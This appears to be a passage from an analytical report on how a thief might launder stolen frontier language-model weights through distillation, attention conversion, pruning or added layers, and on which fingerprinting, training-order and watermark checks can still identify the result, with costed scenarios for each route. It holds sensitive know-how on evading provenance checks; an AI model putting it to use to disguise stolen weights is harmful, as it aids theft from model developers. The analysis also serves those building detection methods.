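The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for a model with 309 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active. The model's developers used specialised versions of it as teachers. Tau2-Bench tests how well a model uses tools while dealing with a customer, and BrowseComp tests whether it can find obscure facts on the web.

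| Benchmark | Before distillation | Best teacher | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Tau2-Bench | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The student matched or slightly beat its teachers on three of these tests and gained almost 90% of the teacher's advantage on SWE-Bench Verified. This is the best evidence that distillation can recover nearly all of a teacher's performance.

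However, all of these students had been pretrained before on-policy distillation began. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) attributes the method's success to the student already having the basic abilities, which kept its outputs close to the teacher's. A network with random weights writes gibberish, and a teacher's feedback on gibberish is of little use. The thief would therefore have to pay to pretrain the fresh student before the cheap copying of skills could begin.

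### Where the losses may be largest

Customers increasingly pay frontier laboratories for agents, which work through long tasks in many steps. There is reason to expect distillation to lose the most capability on these tasks, because a student that learns only from its teacher's work is never trained on the situations its own mistakes lead to. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such errors compound over long tasks.

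A small difference in reliability can then become a large one. Suppose the teacher makes a fatal mistake in one step out of 1,000, and the student in three out of 1,000.

| Steps in the task | Teacher succeeds | Student succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 97% |
| 100 | 90% | 74% |
| 500 | 61% | 22% |

The example leaves out that real agents notice and correct many of their mistakes. But it shows why a student could match its teacher on short problems and still be much worse at tasks that take a day.

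MiMo's BrowseComp result fits this pattern. The student gained only about a third of its teacher's advantage and ended 6.3 points behind. Task length can't fully explain this, because the student did well on SWE-Bench Verified, which also requires many steps. The BrowseComp teacher was the only one of the five trained on examples rather than by reinforcement learning, which may have made its skill harder to pass on in this way.

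*Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tests a method in which the teacher steps in when the student goes wrong. With a student of 1.7 billion parameters and a teacher of 32 billion, it beat the next best distillation method by 10.1 points on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. The gains were largest on tasks whose later steps depended heavily on earlier ones, which suggests that ordinary distillation left the most room for improvement there.

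Reasoning doesn't always transfer well either. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), distillation brought little benefit or did harm on four or five of 15 reasoning tasks, depending on the teachers. Small students sometimes learn more from a weaker teacher's short explanations than from a stronger teacher's long ones. A student the same size as its teacher should have less trouble learning from it, so these results may understate the thief's prospects.

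The MiMo scores could instead overstate a distilled student's ability, because they all come from public benchmarks. A student could nearly match a stronger model on familiar tests but be weaker on new work, as happened with DeepSeek V4 Pro in CAISI's evaluation.

A student that starts from a strong base, with the teacher's weights available, seems likely to recover most of the teacher's skill at mathematics and programming. A fresh student trained on 5 trillion tokens seems likely to fall noticeably short of the teacher, and the gap would probably matter most on long tasks. No published experiment has distilled a frontier model into a fresh network of the same size and compared the two on tasks that take hours.

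### Using the thief's own model as the student

A laboratory of this kind can start from one of its own models rather than from random weights, because any starting point unrelated to the stolen model avoids the weight match. An examiner would then find that the student descends from the thief's earlier model, as an honest successor would. The student's outputs may still contain traces of the teacher, although *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) could readily tell distilled students from their teachers.

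This route skips pretraining, so it can be very cheap. On-policy distillation adds about two operations per student parameter for each token the student writes, bringing the total to about ten when the models are the same size. Training on fifty billion tokens would take three and a half hours at the reference speed and cost about $350,000. Generating text is slow, and *More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026) cautions that distilling agents has overheads besides running the teacher. Even if these multiplied the time and cost by ten, the run would take a day and a half and cost $3.5 million.

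The difficulty is finding a good enough student. Bao and colleagues used students and teachers from the same family, while the thief's model and the stolen model come from different laboratories and were trained on different data. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) notes that a student has more trouble learning from a teacher when the two give high probability to different next tokens. The thief's model also lacks whatever the stolen model gained from better or longer pretraining, and a short distillation run is unlikely to supply it.

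A thief whose pretraining is nearly as good as the owner's could therefore copy most of the owner's post-training for a few million dollars. A thief far behind in pretraining would have to choose between a weaker student and a long, expensive run. Recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training, so pretraining nearly as good as the owner's may be fairly common among laboratories close to the frontier.

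### The price of a weaker student

Lost capability can be measured in months of lead. Suppose a student distilled on 5 trillion tokens matches the owner's model from one month earlier. An eight-month lead then shrinks by that month plus the 12 days of training. Under the squared rule, the lost month is worth $136 million. If the student is three months behind, the loss is $350 million.

Both figures are far larger than the $28 million computing bill, so Q is the most important and least certain part of this route's cost. An estimate based only on token count and chip prices could be several times too low.

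The thief could reduce the loss by training longer, but that also shortens the lead. Going from 5 trillion to 15 trillion tokens takes another 23 days and $56 million of computing. For a student that would otherwise be three months weaker, the extra training is worthwhile only if it closes about six weeks of that gap.

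## Architecture conversion: cheap because it keeps the weights

A thief can also change a stolen model's structure while reusing most of its weights. A conversion that needs 100 billion tokens of training would take under six hours on the thief's cluster and cost about $560,000 in computing, compared with $28 million for the shortest distillation run into a fresh network of the same size. The conversion costs less because it reuses the stolen weights, but white-box checks test for those same weights.

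### Replacing the attention

Attention is the part of a language model that connects each token to earlier ones. For every token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with every earlier token's key, then averages the earlier values, giving most weight to the tokens whose keys match best. The model must store these keys and values, so its memory use grows with the length of the text.

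Linear attention weights each earlier token by the plain product of query and key. The layer can then regroup the sum over earlier tokens:

Σ (q · kᵢ) vᵢ = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q

The bracket on the right doesn't depend on the query, so the layer can store it in place of the separate keys and values and update it with each new token. If keys and values have 128 numbers each, the bracket has 128 × 128, or 16,384. Standard attention stores 256 numbers per token, so after 32,000 tokens it stores 500 times as much. But linear attention can lose details because it compresses the whole text into a summary of fixed size.

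In *RADLADS*, Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025) converted Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models to linear attention. They copied every weight outside the attention layers and reused the old attention weights wherever the new design had an equivalent part. They first trained the new layers to reproduce the old layers' outputs, then trained the whole model to match the original's predictions, and finally trained it on longer texts. This took 350 to 700 million tokens, less than 0.005% of what the original models needed. Converting the 72-billion-parameter model took about 540 accelerator-hours, or $1,100 at the reference price.

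The converted models kept most of their general knowledge but lost much of their ability to reason and to use long texts. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Original | Converted |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 71.7% | 68.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.9% | 61.4% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 79.9% | 50.0% |
| RULER (using texts of 16,000 tokens) | 69.7% | 16.5% |

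Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, retested one of these models and found that it almost never located a fact hidden in a long text, though the original model always did. Their method keeps every fourth attention layer, replaces the rest, and adds a final stage of on-policy distillation with the original model as the teacher. They used 3 billion tokens, 2 billion of them in that final stage.

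| Test | Qwen3-4B | Converted | MiMo-7B | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts in long texts | 99.9% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.7% |
| MATH-500 | 96.4% | 92.0% | 97.0% | 93.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 73.8% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 65.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 63.7% | 40.4% | 67.9% | 47.5% |

The converted models' scores fell most on the hardest problems. Their AIME scores were still rising when training stopped, so a longer run might have recovered more. On very long texts, the converted models needed about a quarter of the memory the originals did and generated roughly twice as many tokens per second under heavy load. A thief short of chips might want this conversion even if nobody ran fingerprint checks.

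How much performance a model loses in conversion depends heavily on the new design and the method. Raje and colleagues converted MiMo-7B to multi-head latent attention, a compact design from DeepSeek, using someone else's recipe and 3 billion tokens of ordinary fine-tuning. The model's MATH-500 score fell from 97% to 27%. But when Goldstein and colleagues converted a Qwen3 model to Softpick, a form of attention that still covers every earlier token, its GSM8K score fell only from 86.1% to 85.7%.

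### Changing the size or depth

Other conversions leave the attention design alone and change how many parts the model has, or how often it uses them.

| Conversion | What the new model keeps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Upcycling | A smaller model's weights, as the start of a larger mixture of experts | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, from Qwen1.5-1.8B |
| Adding layers | Every layer, some of them twice | SOLAR-10.7B, from Mistral-7B |
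| Pruning | Selected layers, channels or individual weights | Llama-3.2-1B, from Llama-3.1-8B |
| Adding recurrence | Selected layers, some of which run repeatedly | A looped model built from Llama-3.2-1B |

A model that has been upcycled or given extra layers needs further training before it works well. On the thief's cluster, every 100 billion tokens of ordinary training takes about 4.2 hours and costs $420,000. Making the reference model 50% deeper, as SOLAR's developers did with Mistral-7B, would raise this to about 6.3 hours and $630,000. It would also increase the cost of running the model by 50% for as long as the thief used it.

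Adding recurrence can take even more compute. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) built a model from eight of Llama-3.2-1B's 16 layers. The new model's first two and last two layers run once, and the middle four run 32 times on average. At that depth, each token passes through 132 layers instead of 16, so running the model takes about eight times as much compute. Training takes only about four times as much per token, because the method calculates weight adjustments for only the last eight passes through the middle layers.

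The extra computing can make a model more capable. Given the same training compute, looped versions of three small models did better at mathematics than the originals, despite having fewer parameters. The looped models first needed training on general text to recover what they lost when layers were removed.

### How much the inherited weights are worth

In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared pruning with training from scratch. They pretrained a model with Llama-3.1-8B's design on 200 billion tokens, removed about half its parameters, and retrained what remained on 50 billion more. They then trained networks of the same reduced shape from random weights, on either 50 billion or 250 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks.

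| Pruning method | Random start, 50 billion | Pruned, 50 billion | Random start, 250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron, layers | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Minitron, channels | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| FLAP | 57.7% | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| Sheared LLaMA | 58.4% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| Wanda, regular pattern | 61.5% | 66.7% | 66.2% |
| Wanda, any weights | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |
| SparseGPT, regular pattern | 62.1% | 66.7% | 67.1% |
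| SparseGPT, any weights | 61.9% | 67.5% | 66.3% |

When both models were trained on 50 billion tokens, the pruned model scored 3.7 to 8.8 points higher than the one trained from scratch in every comparison. When the model trained from scratch got 250 billion tokens, the pruned model still scored higher with five of the eight pruning methods. Xu and colleagues conclude that longer training can match pruning that removes whole layers or channels, but not pruning that removes scattered individual weights. Their averages fit that conclusion only loosely, because FLAP and Sheared LLaMA remove whole components and still scored higher than the model trained for longer.

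The 250-billion-token comparison applies to a developer who must also pay to pretrain the larger model. A thief gets that pretraining free, so the 50-billion-token comparison is closer to the thief's situation. The reference model also had 250 times as much pretraining as the model in this study, so its weights are probably a more valuable starting point.

The advantage of starting from a pruned model shrank as more parameters were removed. When Xu and colleagues removed 81% of them, the pruned model did about as well as a randomly initialized one trained on the same 50 billion tokens.

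McLeish and colleagues ran a similar comparison with their looped model. They trained one copy from Llama's layers and another from random weights, each on about 120 billion tokens. The copy with Llama's layers started with a higher error, but its error then stayed consistently below the other's. Extrapolating the two curves suggests that the copy with random weights would need about 950 billion tokens to catch up, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. That is about eight times the length of the experiment, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the advantage of inheriting the layers was clearly large.

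Most of the capability that a converted model keeps from the original may lie outside the attention layers. When Goldstein and colleagues started the new attention layers from random weights, the converted model was consistently worse but still surprisingly good. They suspect that factual knowledge sits mainly in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Freezing those layers hurt performance, so the researchers let them adapt, but only in small steps to avoid overwriting what was stored there. A thief who limits the changes in the same way also preserves weights that a fingerprint check could compare with the original's.

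### What conversion would cost the thief

The rule for distillation gives eight operations per parameter per token when the original and converted models are the same size. A conversion of the reference model with 100 billion tokens therefore takes

8 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^11 = 4 × 10^23 operations

or 5.6 hours. With an eight-month lead worth $610 million, the delay costs about $1.2 million, which brings the total to roughly $1.7 million.

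It isn't clear how many tokens a model this large would need. Goldstein and colleagues used about the same number for 7 billion parameters as for 72 billion, and the larger model kept a similar share of its MMLU score. If the number needed doesn't grow with model size, 100 billion tokens is far more than enough. Raje and colleagues used up to 0.75 tokens per parameter, which would mean 375 billion tokens for the reference model. That run would take 21 hours and cost about $6 million, including the cost of delay. If slow text generation made the run take ten times as long, the total would be about $64 million, close to the $70 million that the thief in the first example would pay for laundering.

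Engineering could cost more than either run. Goldstein and colleagues warn that each new design needs meticulous testing. They had to replace one common component because it made training unstable in models of about 14 billion parameters and above. Two weeks of this work after the theft would cost the thief about $68 million in delay. A well-prepared thief could do much of the work beforehand on its own models, if it knew roughly what the stolen model looked like.

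Lost capability is an even bigger risk. If conversion set the model back by one month, the loss would be about $143 million. The converted Qwen3-4B dropped more than 20 points on AIME, so an analyst shouldn't assume that Q is small just because the computing is cheap.

### Restructured models that MDIR recognised

MDIR looks for a shared coordinate system in two models' embeddings and then compares their layers. In addition to the LeaFBench results for MDIR, Zhang and Goldstein report a test on 25 models, including some made by several kinds of conversion. MDIR found every relationship they knew of among these models.

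The most informative case is Llama-3.2-1B, a pruned model with half as many layers and channels as Llama-3.1-8B. MDIR still gave a p-value of 10^−6,918. It also identified which layers Meta kept: the first six, every third one from the 9th to the 30th, and the last two.

According to McLeish and colleagues, Meta pruned Llama-3.2-1B and then trained it on 9 trillion tokens, with two larger Llama models as teachers. Qwen2.5-Coder, which kept its structure, had 5.5 trillion tokens of further training. Pruning and further training together weakened the evidence. AWM, the check built to survive heavy retraining, found a similarity of nearly 4% for Llama-3.2-1B and about 38% for Qwen2.5-Coder. Nobody has separated how much of the drop came from pruning and how much from training.

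MDIR linked the upcycled Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B to Qwen1.5-1.8B with a p-value of 10^−361,049. The two models' embeddings and attention layers lined up with no sign of reordering. MDIR also linked Qwen2-57B-A14B to Qwen2-7B.

SOLAR-10.7B has 48 layers, while Mistral-7B has 32. Zhang and Goldstein compared the matrices that produce attention values in the two models and found that SOLAR consists of Mistral's first 24 layers followed by its last 24, so the middle 16 appear twice. SOLAR's developers reported the same structure. An older check, REEF, produced only a blurred version of the pattern.

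MDIR also matched two RWKV-7 models, which use a form of linear attention, to their predecessors. Those were earlier RWKV models, so the result doesn't show how well MDIR would work on a standard model converted to linear attention. A conversion like RADLADS starts with the original model's embeddings, so they are an obvious part to check for a match with MDIR.

### The Stanford independence tests

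Zhu and colleagues, at Stanford, test whether two models began from separate random weights, so their tests can't catch distillation into a fresh network. The first group of tests compares a model with shuffled copies. With 99 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, however close the match. To get smaller p-values without making thousands of copies, Zhu and colleagues pair each hidden unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, one to one. In related models, unit 1 usually pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2 and so on. In unrelated models the pairing is random, so they can calculate how often a given result would occur by chance. They then combine the p-values from all the layers.

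They ran these tests on the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with the design of Llama 2 7B. The tests identified all 69 related pairs, and the pairing method gave p-values below 10^−307, too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. As a control, they trained two models of identical design on the same data from different random weights, and the tests found no relationship between them. They also examined Miqu, a 70-billion-parameter model that leaked from the French company Mistral, and confirmed that it descended from Llama 2 70B.

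The robust test, which reordering doesn't defeat, measures how well the pairings from the two sets of incoming weights agree:

r = 1 − 6 × Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / (h × (h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units, and aᵢ and bᵢ are unit i's partners in the first and second pairings. Suppose a layer has four units and the first pairing gives them partners 3, 1, 4 and 2. If the second pairing gives the same partners, r is 1. If it gives 1, 2, 3 and 4, the squared differences sum to 10 and r is 0. Two pairings of four units could agree by luck, but this is far less likely in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 14,336 units.

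The robust test can compare any layer of one model with any layer of another, even if their widths differ. Zhu and colleagues used it to trace all 28 layers of Llama-3.2-3B, and 13 of the 16 in Llama-3.2-1B, to layers of Llama-3.1-8B. For designs without two sets of incoming weights, such as GPT-2, they trained a stand-in layer that has two sets to imitate each original layer, then compared the stand-ins. This linked GPT-2 to a fine-tuned version of itself with a score of 10^−61, while an unrelated model scored 0.36.

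The researchers replaced Vicuna's feed-forward layers one at a time, training each new layer from random weights to imitate the old one. The test then compared each new layer with the corresponding layer in Llama 2. The score was 10^−174 or lower for 31 of the 32 layers, and 10^−26 for the other, which had learned to imitate the original poorly. Imitating the old layer's outputs evidently led the new layer to develop similar hidden units.

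StripedHyena-7B, a hybrid of attention and another design, gave a less uniform result. Zhu and colleagues found signs that it shares parts with Mistral-7B. The table shows the p-values for the embeddings and the first layer's matrices.

| Weights compared | p-value |
|---|---|
| Embeddings | 10^−16 |
| Attention query | 10^−189 |
| Attention key | 10^−7 |
| Attention value | 10^−114 |
| Attention output | 0.01 |
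| Feed-forward, first incoming set | 0.52 |
| Feed-forward, second incoming set | 0.72 |
| Feed-forward, outgoing | 10^−79 |

An examiner who checked only the incoming feed-forward weights would have found no match. So after a conversion, a missing match in one part of a model is weak evidence that the rest is original.

### Checks that need matching shapes

A check that compares two models' matrices entry by entry or row by row can't run if the matrices differ in size. The table draws on Zhang and Goldstein's comparison of white-box checks and, for the other checks, on their published requirements and results.

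| Check | Can compare models of different widths? |
|---|---|
| Shuffled-copy tests | No |
| Centered residual score | No |
| HuRef | No |
| Gradient | No |
| Robust independence test | Yes |
| MDIR | Yes |
| AWM | Yes |
| REEF | Yes |
| PDF | Yes |
| SeedPrints | Yes, if both models use the same tokenizer |

The residual score also needs both models to have the same number of layers, so SOLAR's extra layers would rule it out even though the width didn't change. RADLADS replaces the attention but keeps the number of layers and the size of the feed-forward matrices, so a check that uses only those matrices could still run.

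Pruning a model or adding layers can therefore disable some checks at little cost. This lowers p only if the examiner has no better check, and two better ones, MDIR and the robust independence test, are public.

### Weights kept and evidence left

A thief who keeps more of the weights needs less retraining but leaves more for an examiner to find. Switching to a new attention design can keep nearly all the weights and cost under $2 million. Training a fresh network keeps none of them and costs at least $85 million in computing and delay for a full-size student, not counting any loss of capability.

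A thief who prunes a stolen model heavily enough to lose the benefit of its weights may still fail to hide where they came from. Llama-3.2-1B has over 80% fewer parameters than its parent, which is about the level of pruning at which Xu and colleagues found that the remaining weights gave little advantage over random ones. MDIR and the robust independence test still linked it to its parent after 9 trillion tokens of further training. The comparison supports the conclusion only loosely, because Meta used a different pruning recipe and far more training than Xu and colleagues did.

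Training the full-size reference model on the same number of tokens, 9 trillion, would take about 16 days and cost $113 million including the cost of delay, more than the thief's whole laundering budget in the first example.

These results all come from developers who converted models for efficiency or research, mostly publicly. The largest converted model with a published conversion cost has 72 billion parameters, about a seventh of the reference model's active count. The published MDIR and independence-test results don't cover any standard model converted wholly to linear attention, or any that a developer restructured and then retrained at full size to escape a check. Nobody has measured p or the lost capability Q for such a model.

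## What can still identify a laundered model

A thief has both sets of weights, so it can run the published white-box checks on its laundered model, but a model that passes them may still be identifiable. The owner may have information that the thief never copied, such as the order of the training data or the key to a secret mark, and the thief can't run a test that needs it. Checks also improve after the thief has published the weights and can't take them back. AWM, for instance, recognised heavily retrained models that the older HuRef had missed.

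### The order of the training data

Developers usually shuffle their training data, and a language model tends to retain slightly more of what it saw late in training than early. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use this to test whether a suspect model derives from the owner's, without needing the suspect's weights. The examiner samples texts from the owner's training data and finds the probability that the suspect model assigns to each. If the suspect derives from the owner's model, texts seen later in training should tend to have slightly higher probabilities. If it doesn't, the correlation between probability and training order should be close to zero, whatever the data contained, because the order was random.

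The correlation is tiny even for a true copy, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the examiner needs many texts. If two models are unrelated and r is their rank correlation over n texts, r√n roughly follows a standard normal distribution. A correlation of 0.01 over 10,000 texts gives a value of 1, and chance alone would produce a value at least that high about one time in six. The same correlation over a million texts gives a value of 10, with a p-value of about 10^−23.

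Some texts are easier to predict than others, which hides the effect of order. The examiner can correct for this by subtracting the scores of an independent reference model. In one test on a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, 20 million tokens gave a p-value of 0.21 without a reference and 10^−19 with a similar model as the reference. A Llama model from another developer was a much worse reference and gave 0.008.

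The researchers, all at Stanford University, used Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models whose training order is known.

| Suspect model | Text used in the test | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 29 models derived from Pythia, 1 to 12 billion parameters | 6.4 million tokens | 10^−8 or lower for 25 of them |
| 12 models from the OLMo family, 7 billion parameters | 64 to 320 million tokens | 10^−27 to 10^−5 |
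| Pythia, after its training had doubled in length | 2.6 million tokens | 10^−66 |
| OLMo, after 544 billion more tokens | 64 million tokens | below 10^−10 |
| OLMo-1.7, after 2.3 trillion more tokens | 256 million tokens | below 10^−4 |
| OLMo, with one sampled token per prompt | 3 million prompts | 0.0002 |

The token counts in the first two rows come from the paper's appendix; its main text gives smaller ones. The four Pythia derivatives that missed the 10^−8 threshold were all among the smallest tested, and three had also become much worse at predicting general text. The test also found an apparent labelling error. A public Pythia model supposedly trained on a de-duplicated dataset matched the order of the original dataset instead, with a p-value of 10^−60.

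The OLMo-1.7 result matters most to a thief relying on continued pretraining. Training the reference model on 2.3 trillion tokens would take four days and cost nearly $10 million in computing, and a trace of the original training order could still remain. The evidence is from small models, though. Larger Pythia models gave stronger signals than smaller ones, which suggests the test might work well at frontier size, but the reference model also trained on far more data than any of the models tested.

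Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that querying a commercial service with 64 million tokens would cost about $179 at OpenAI's May 2025 prices for a small model, which is negligible compared with the cost of laundering. A hostile service might refuse millions of odd prompts, but a thief who publishes the weights has no way to block them.

This test only requires the owner to have kept a record of the order, not to plant a mark or run the stolen model. To convince outsiders without publishing all its data, the owner could disclose the order of one part, such as the Wikipedia articles.

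Two other methods use only text from the suspect model, and the owner does not need to choose the prompts. One counts phrases that the text shares with each batch of training data. For an unmodified Pythia model, it reached a median p-value of 0.025 with 1.3 million tokens and 0.0003 with 19 million. The other compares the owner's model with copies that repeat the last part of training in a different order. With two such copies of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, it reached a median p-value of 0.001 with 640 tokens. Repeating the last 1% of the reference model's pretraining would cost the owner about $2 million per copy. Both methods were considerably weaker after further training of the suspect model, so they are better suited to a stolen model that the thief has not laundered.

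A student distilled into a fresh network is harder to identify because it never trained on the owner's data in the owner's order. The teacher's text carries a faint trace of that order, but Kuditipudi and colleagues didn't test whether a student picks it up. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. Given the first 60% of each problem in a public mathematics test, one Qwen model could complete 54.6% of the problems word for word. Two students that DeepSeek made by distilling its R1 model into versions of Qwen's mathematics models completed at most 3.4%. Verbatim recall is a much cruder signal than a correlation over a million texts, so the training-order test might still detect a trace.

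### Marks in the teacher's text

An owner can also mark the text its model generates, so that a student model trained on that text inherits the mark. In the usual scheme, a secret key and the last few tokens divide the vocabulary into a green half and a red half, and the model picks green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. This scheme favours every green token equally.

In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu and colleagues instead favour the green tokens that a student is most likely to learn. They use a small proxy model as a stand-in for the unknown student. If the proxy gives a token the probability q, and gives all green tokens together the probability L, the adjustment is

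q × (1 − L) for a green token, and −q × L for a red one

Suppose two green tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, and one red token has 0.4. L is then 0.6, and the adjustments are 0.20, 0.04 and −0.24. The rare green token hardly changes, which helps the text stay coherent.

To test a suspect, the owner measures how often it picks green tokens. An unrelated model should do so about half the time. If the share is g over n positions, the p-value is at most

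exp(−2n × (g − 0.5)²)

so 52% green over 10,000 positions gives 0.0003.

In the researchers' most realistic test, the student came from a different family than the proxy, and the owner could see only the student's text. The method detected 55 of 100 marked students, compared with 24 for an ordinary watermark. It raised no false alarms among 100 unmarked students, but with a sample that small, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Marking at this strength also reduced the teacher's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems to 67%, compared with about 80% at a weaker setting.

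*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) calculates how training on the suspect's answers would change the weights of a small, unrelated model. It does the same for teacher text marked with the real key and for text marked with 999 decoy keys, then removes the changes that all models have in common. If the real key's changes match the suspect's most closely of the 1,000, the p-value is 0.001. At that threshold, the method detected 79% of 1,200 distilled students when the mark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. Most of the students it missed had learned little from the teacher.

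Both methods assume that the owner generates the text. That is realistic when a firm queries a commercial service. Text from Claude models, for instance, now carries watermarks, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. But a thief who runs the stolen weights in its own data centre generates unmarked text. As a control, Chang and colleagues trained 50 students on unmarked text from the same teacher, and their method flagged none of them.

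A watermark in a model's weights can still identify it after laundering. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) explains that the watermark has to be in the weights if someone else controls how the model generates text. *OpenStamp* (2026) alters the model's final layer so that all its text carries the mark without any special sampling. In *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026) tested OpenStamp on two models with about 7 billion parameters each. After ordinary modifications, they detected between 12% and 95% of marked texts and wrongly flagged none of the 500 unmarked texts from each model.

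*TextSeal* (2026) found that three different watermarks passed from a teacher model's text to a student model trained on it. A watermark in stolen weights could therefore reach a student even if the thief runs the teacher, but these papers test the two steps, from weights to text and from text to student, separately.

In *Asking Back* (2026), the mark consists of habits in how a model interacts with users, rather than its word choice. Student models from three families retained between 45% and 89% of the marked behaviour. A thief can't list every trace a laundered model might contain, because owners can keep inventing new ones.

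### Finding a student without a mark

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, need no mark, so their method could in principle apply whoever ran the teacher. They compare the suspect with an earlier version of itself. For each possible teacher, they measure how much better the later version predicts that teacher's text:

score = earlier version's error − later version's error

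Suppose the error on the stolen model's text falls from 0.90 to 0.60 between versions, while the error on every other candidate's text falls from 0.90 to 0.80. The stolen model scores 0.30 and the others score 0.10, so the margin of 0.20 points to the stolen model. The examiner concludes that the model was distilled from the stolen one only if the margin is significantly above a threshold set on known cases.

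The method detected 13 of 19 students that the researchers had distilled themselves, including all 12 taught by reasoning models but only one of the seven taught by an ordinary model. To measure false alarms, the researchers removed the true teacher from the list of candidates. The method then wrongly named another model for five of the 19 students when its threshold came from cases with different teachers, but for none when the cases had the same teachers. An owner could avoid some of those errors by distilling its own model into a few test students first.

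The examiner needs the teacher's full reasoning and the suspect's token probabilities, which can be computed from published weights. When Rawat and colleagues used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, they could no longer identify it as the teacher of any student they tested. An owner has its own model's reasoning, so this requirement limits outside researchers more than owners.

An earlier version of the suspect model may be harder to find. If the thief distils the stolen model into one of its own public models, the original public model is a natural reference, but a new network has no earlier version. Rawat and colleagues faced this problem with OpenAI's GPT-OSS and had to use the much older GPT-2 XL, which left their conclusion highly uncertain.

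*Poster* (Chen and Du, 2026) reports better results with a method based on groups of test models. It flagged every distilled suspect and no independent one at a 2% false-alarm level. But the method relies on the owner's logs of the questions the suspect's developer asked, and a thief who has the weights sends the owner's model no questions.

| Method | What the owner needs | Could it work if the thief runs the teacher? |
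|---|---|---|
| Training-order test | A record of the training order | Yes for weight descendants; untested for distilled students |
| Antidistillation fingerprinting | To generate the student's training text with a secret key | No |
| Watermark Basins | To generate the student's training text with a secret key | No |
| Mark in the weights | A mark in the copy that the thief took | Possibly |
| Reference-based detection | An earlier version of the suspect | Yes, but less reliable for unfamiliar teachers |
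| Test models and query logs | Logs of the suspect's queries | No |

### Resemblance is weak evidence

Models trained on similar data give similar answers, so an examiner can't infer copying from similar behaviour alone. Kuditipudi and colleagues showed this with two Pythia models of 1.4 billion parameters, which EleutherAI had trained separately on nearly the same data. Their outputs had a similarity of 0.798, higher than the 0.771 for a true derivative of one of them. An earlier published test based on such similarities would have classified the two independent models as related, with a p-value of about 10^−5.

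Simple similarity measures are no better at identifying teachers. Rawat and colleagues tried six measures of shared wording or probability on six students of GPT-OSS-120B, and every measure gave the wrong teacher for all six students.

A match with a random shuffle or a secret key is much stronger evidence. An honest developer might use the same web pages and arrive at the same answers, but it could match a shuffle or key it never saw only by chance, and the examiner can calculate the probability of that.

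Even then, the match proves a link to the owner's model, not theft of its weights. The suspect's developer might have trained on the model's outputs, obtained by querying a public service or collecting web pages the model had written. These explanations are much less plausible if the owner never released the model, so any link is stronger evidence against a thief who took an unreleased one.

### When another round stops paying

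The thief has to decide how much laundering to do without seeing most of this evidence. The following example uses invented figures. An examiner has a 40% chance of identifying the model as it stands, and each further round of laundering takes 12 days and halves that chance. The computing for each round costs $29 million on the reference cluster, and the delay takes roughly $56 million off the value of an eight-month lead worth $610 million. Each round therefore costs about $85 million.

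| Round | Chance of identification | Saving if the penalty is $100 million | Saving if the penalty is $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% to 20% | $20 million | $200 million |
| 2 | 20% to 10% | $10 million | $100 million |
| 3 | 10% to 5% | $5 million | $50 million |
| 4 | 5% to 2.5% | $2.5 million | $25 million |

With the low penalty, even the first round costs more than four times what it saves, so the thief should release the model as it is. With the high penalty, the first two rounds save more than they cost, but the third doesn't, so the thief stops after spending $170 million, with a 10% chance of identification. Another round is worthwhile only while the chance of identification is above twice the cost of a round divided by the penalty, or 17% with the high penalty.

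This assumes the thief knows that each round works. Suppose the thief instead thinks there is an even chance that further laundering does nothing against the test the owner will use. The first round then lowers the expected chance from 40% to 30%, the average of 20% and 40%. The same $85 million buys a reduction of 10 percentage points instead of 20, so each point costs twice as much. With the high penalty, the round still saves $100 million and is just worth doing. A second round would lower the expected chance only to 25% and save $50 million, so the thief stops after one.

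The thief's laundering costs and expected penalty now total $385 million, compared with $270 million if it could be sure the rounds worked and $400 million if it did no further laundering. Being unable to check the results therefore reduces the value of the option to continue from $130 million to $15 million.

Some of the risk may also come from evidence outside the model, such as network records or a former employee's memory, and training can't reduce that part. If such evidence accounts for 10 of the original 40 percentage points, even a thief who is sure that laundering works should stop after one round, when the chance of identification is still 25%.

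## The account worked through for three thieves

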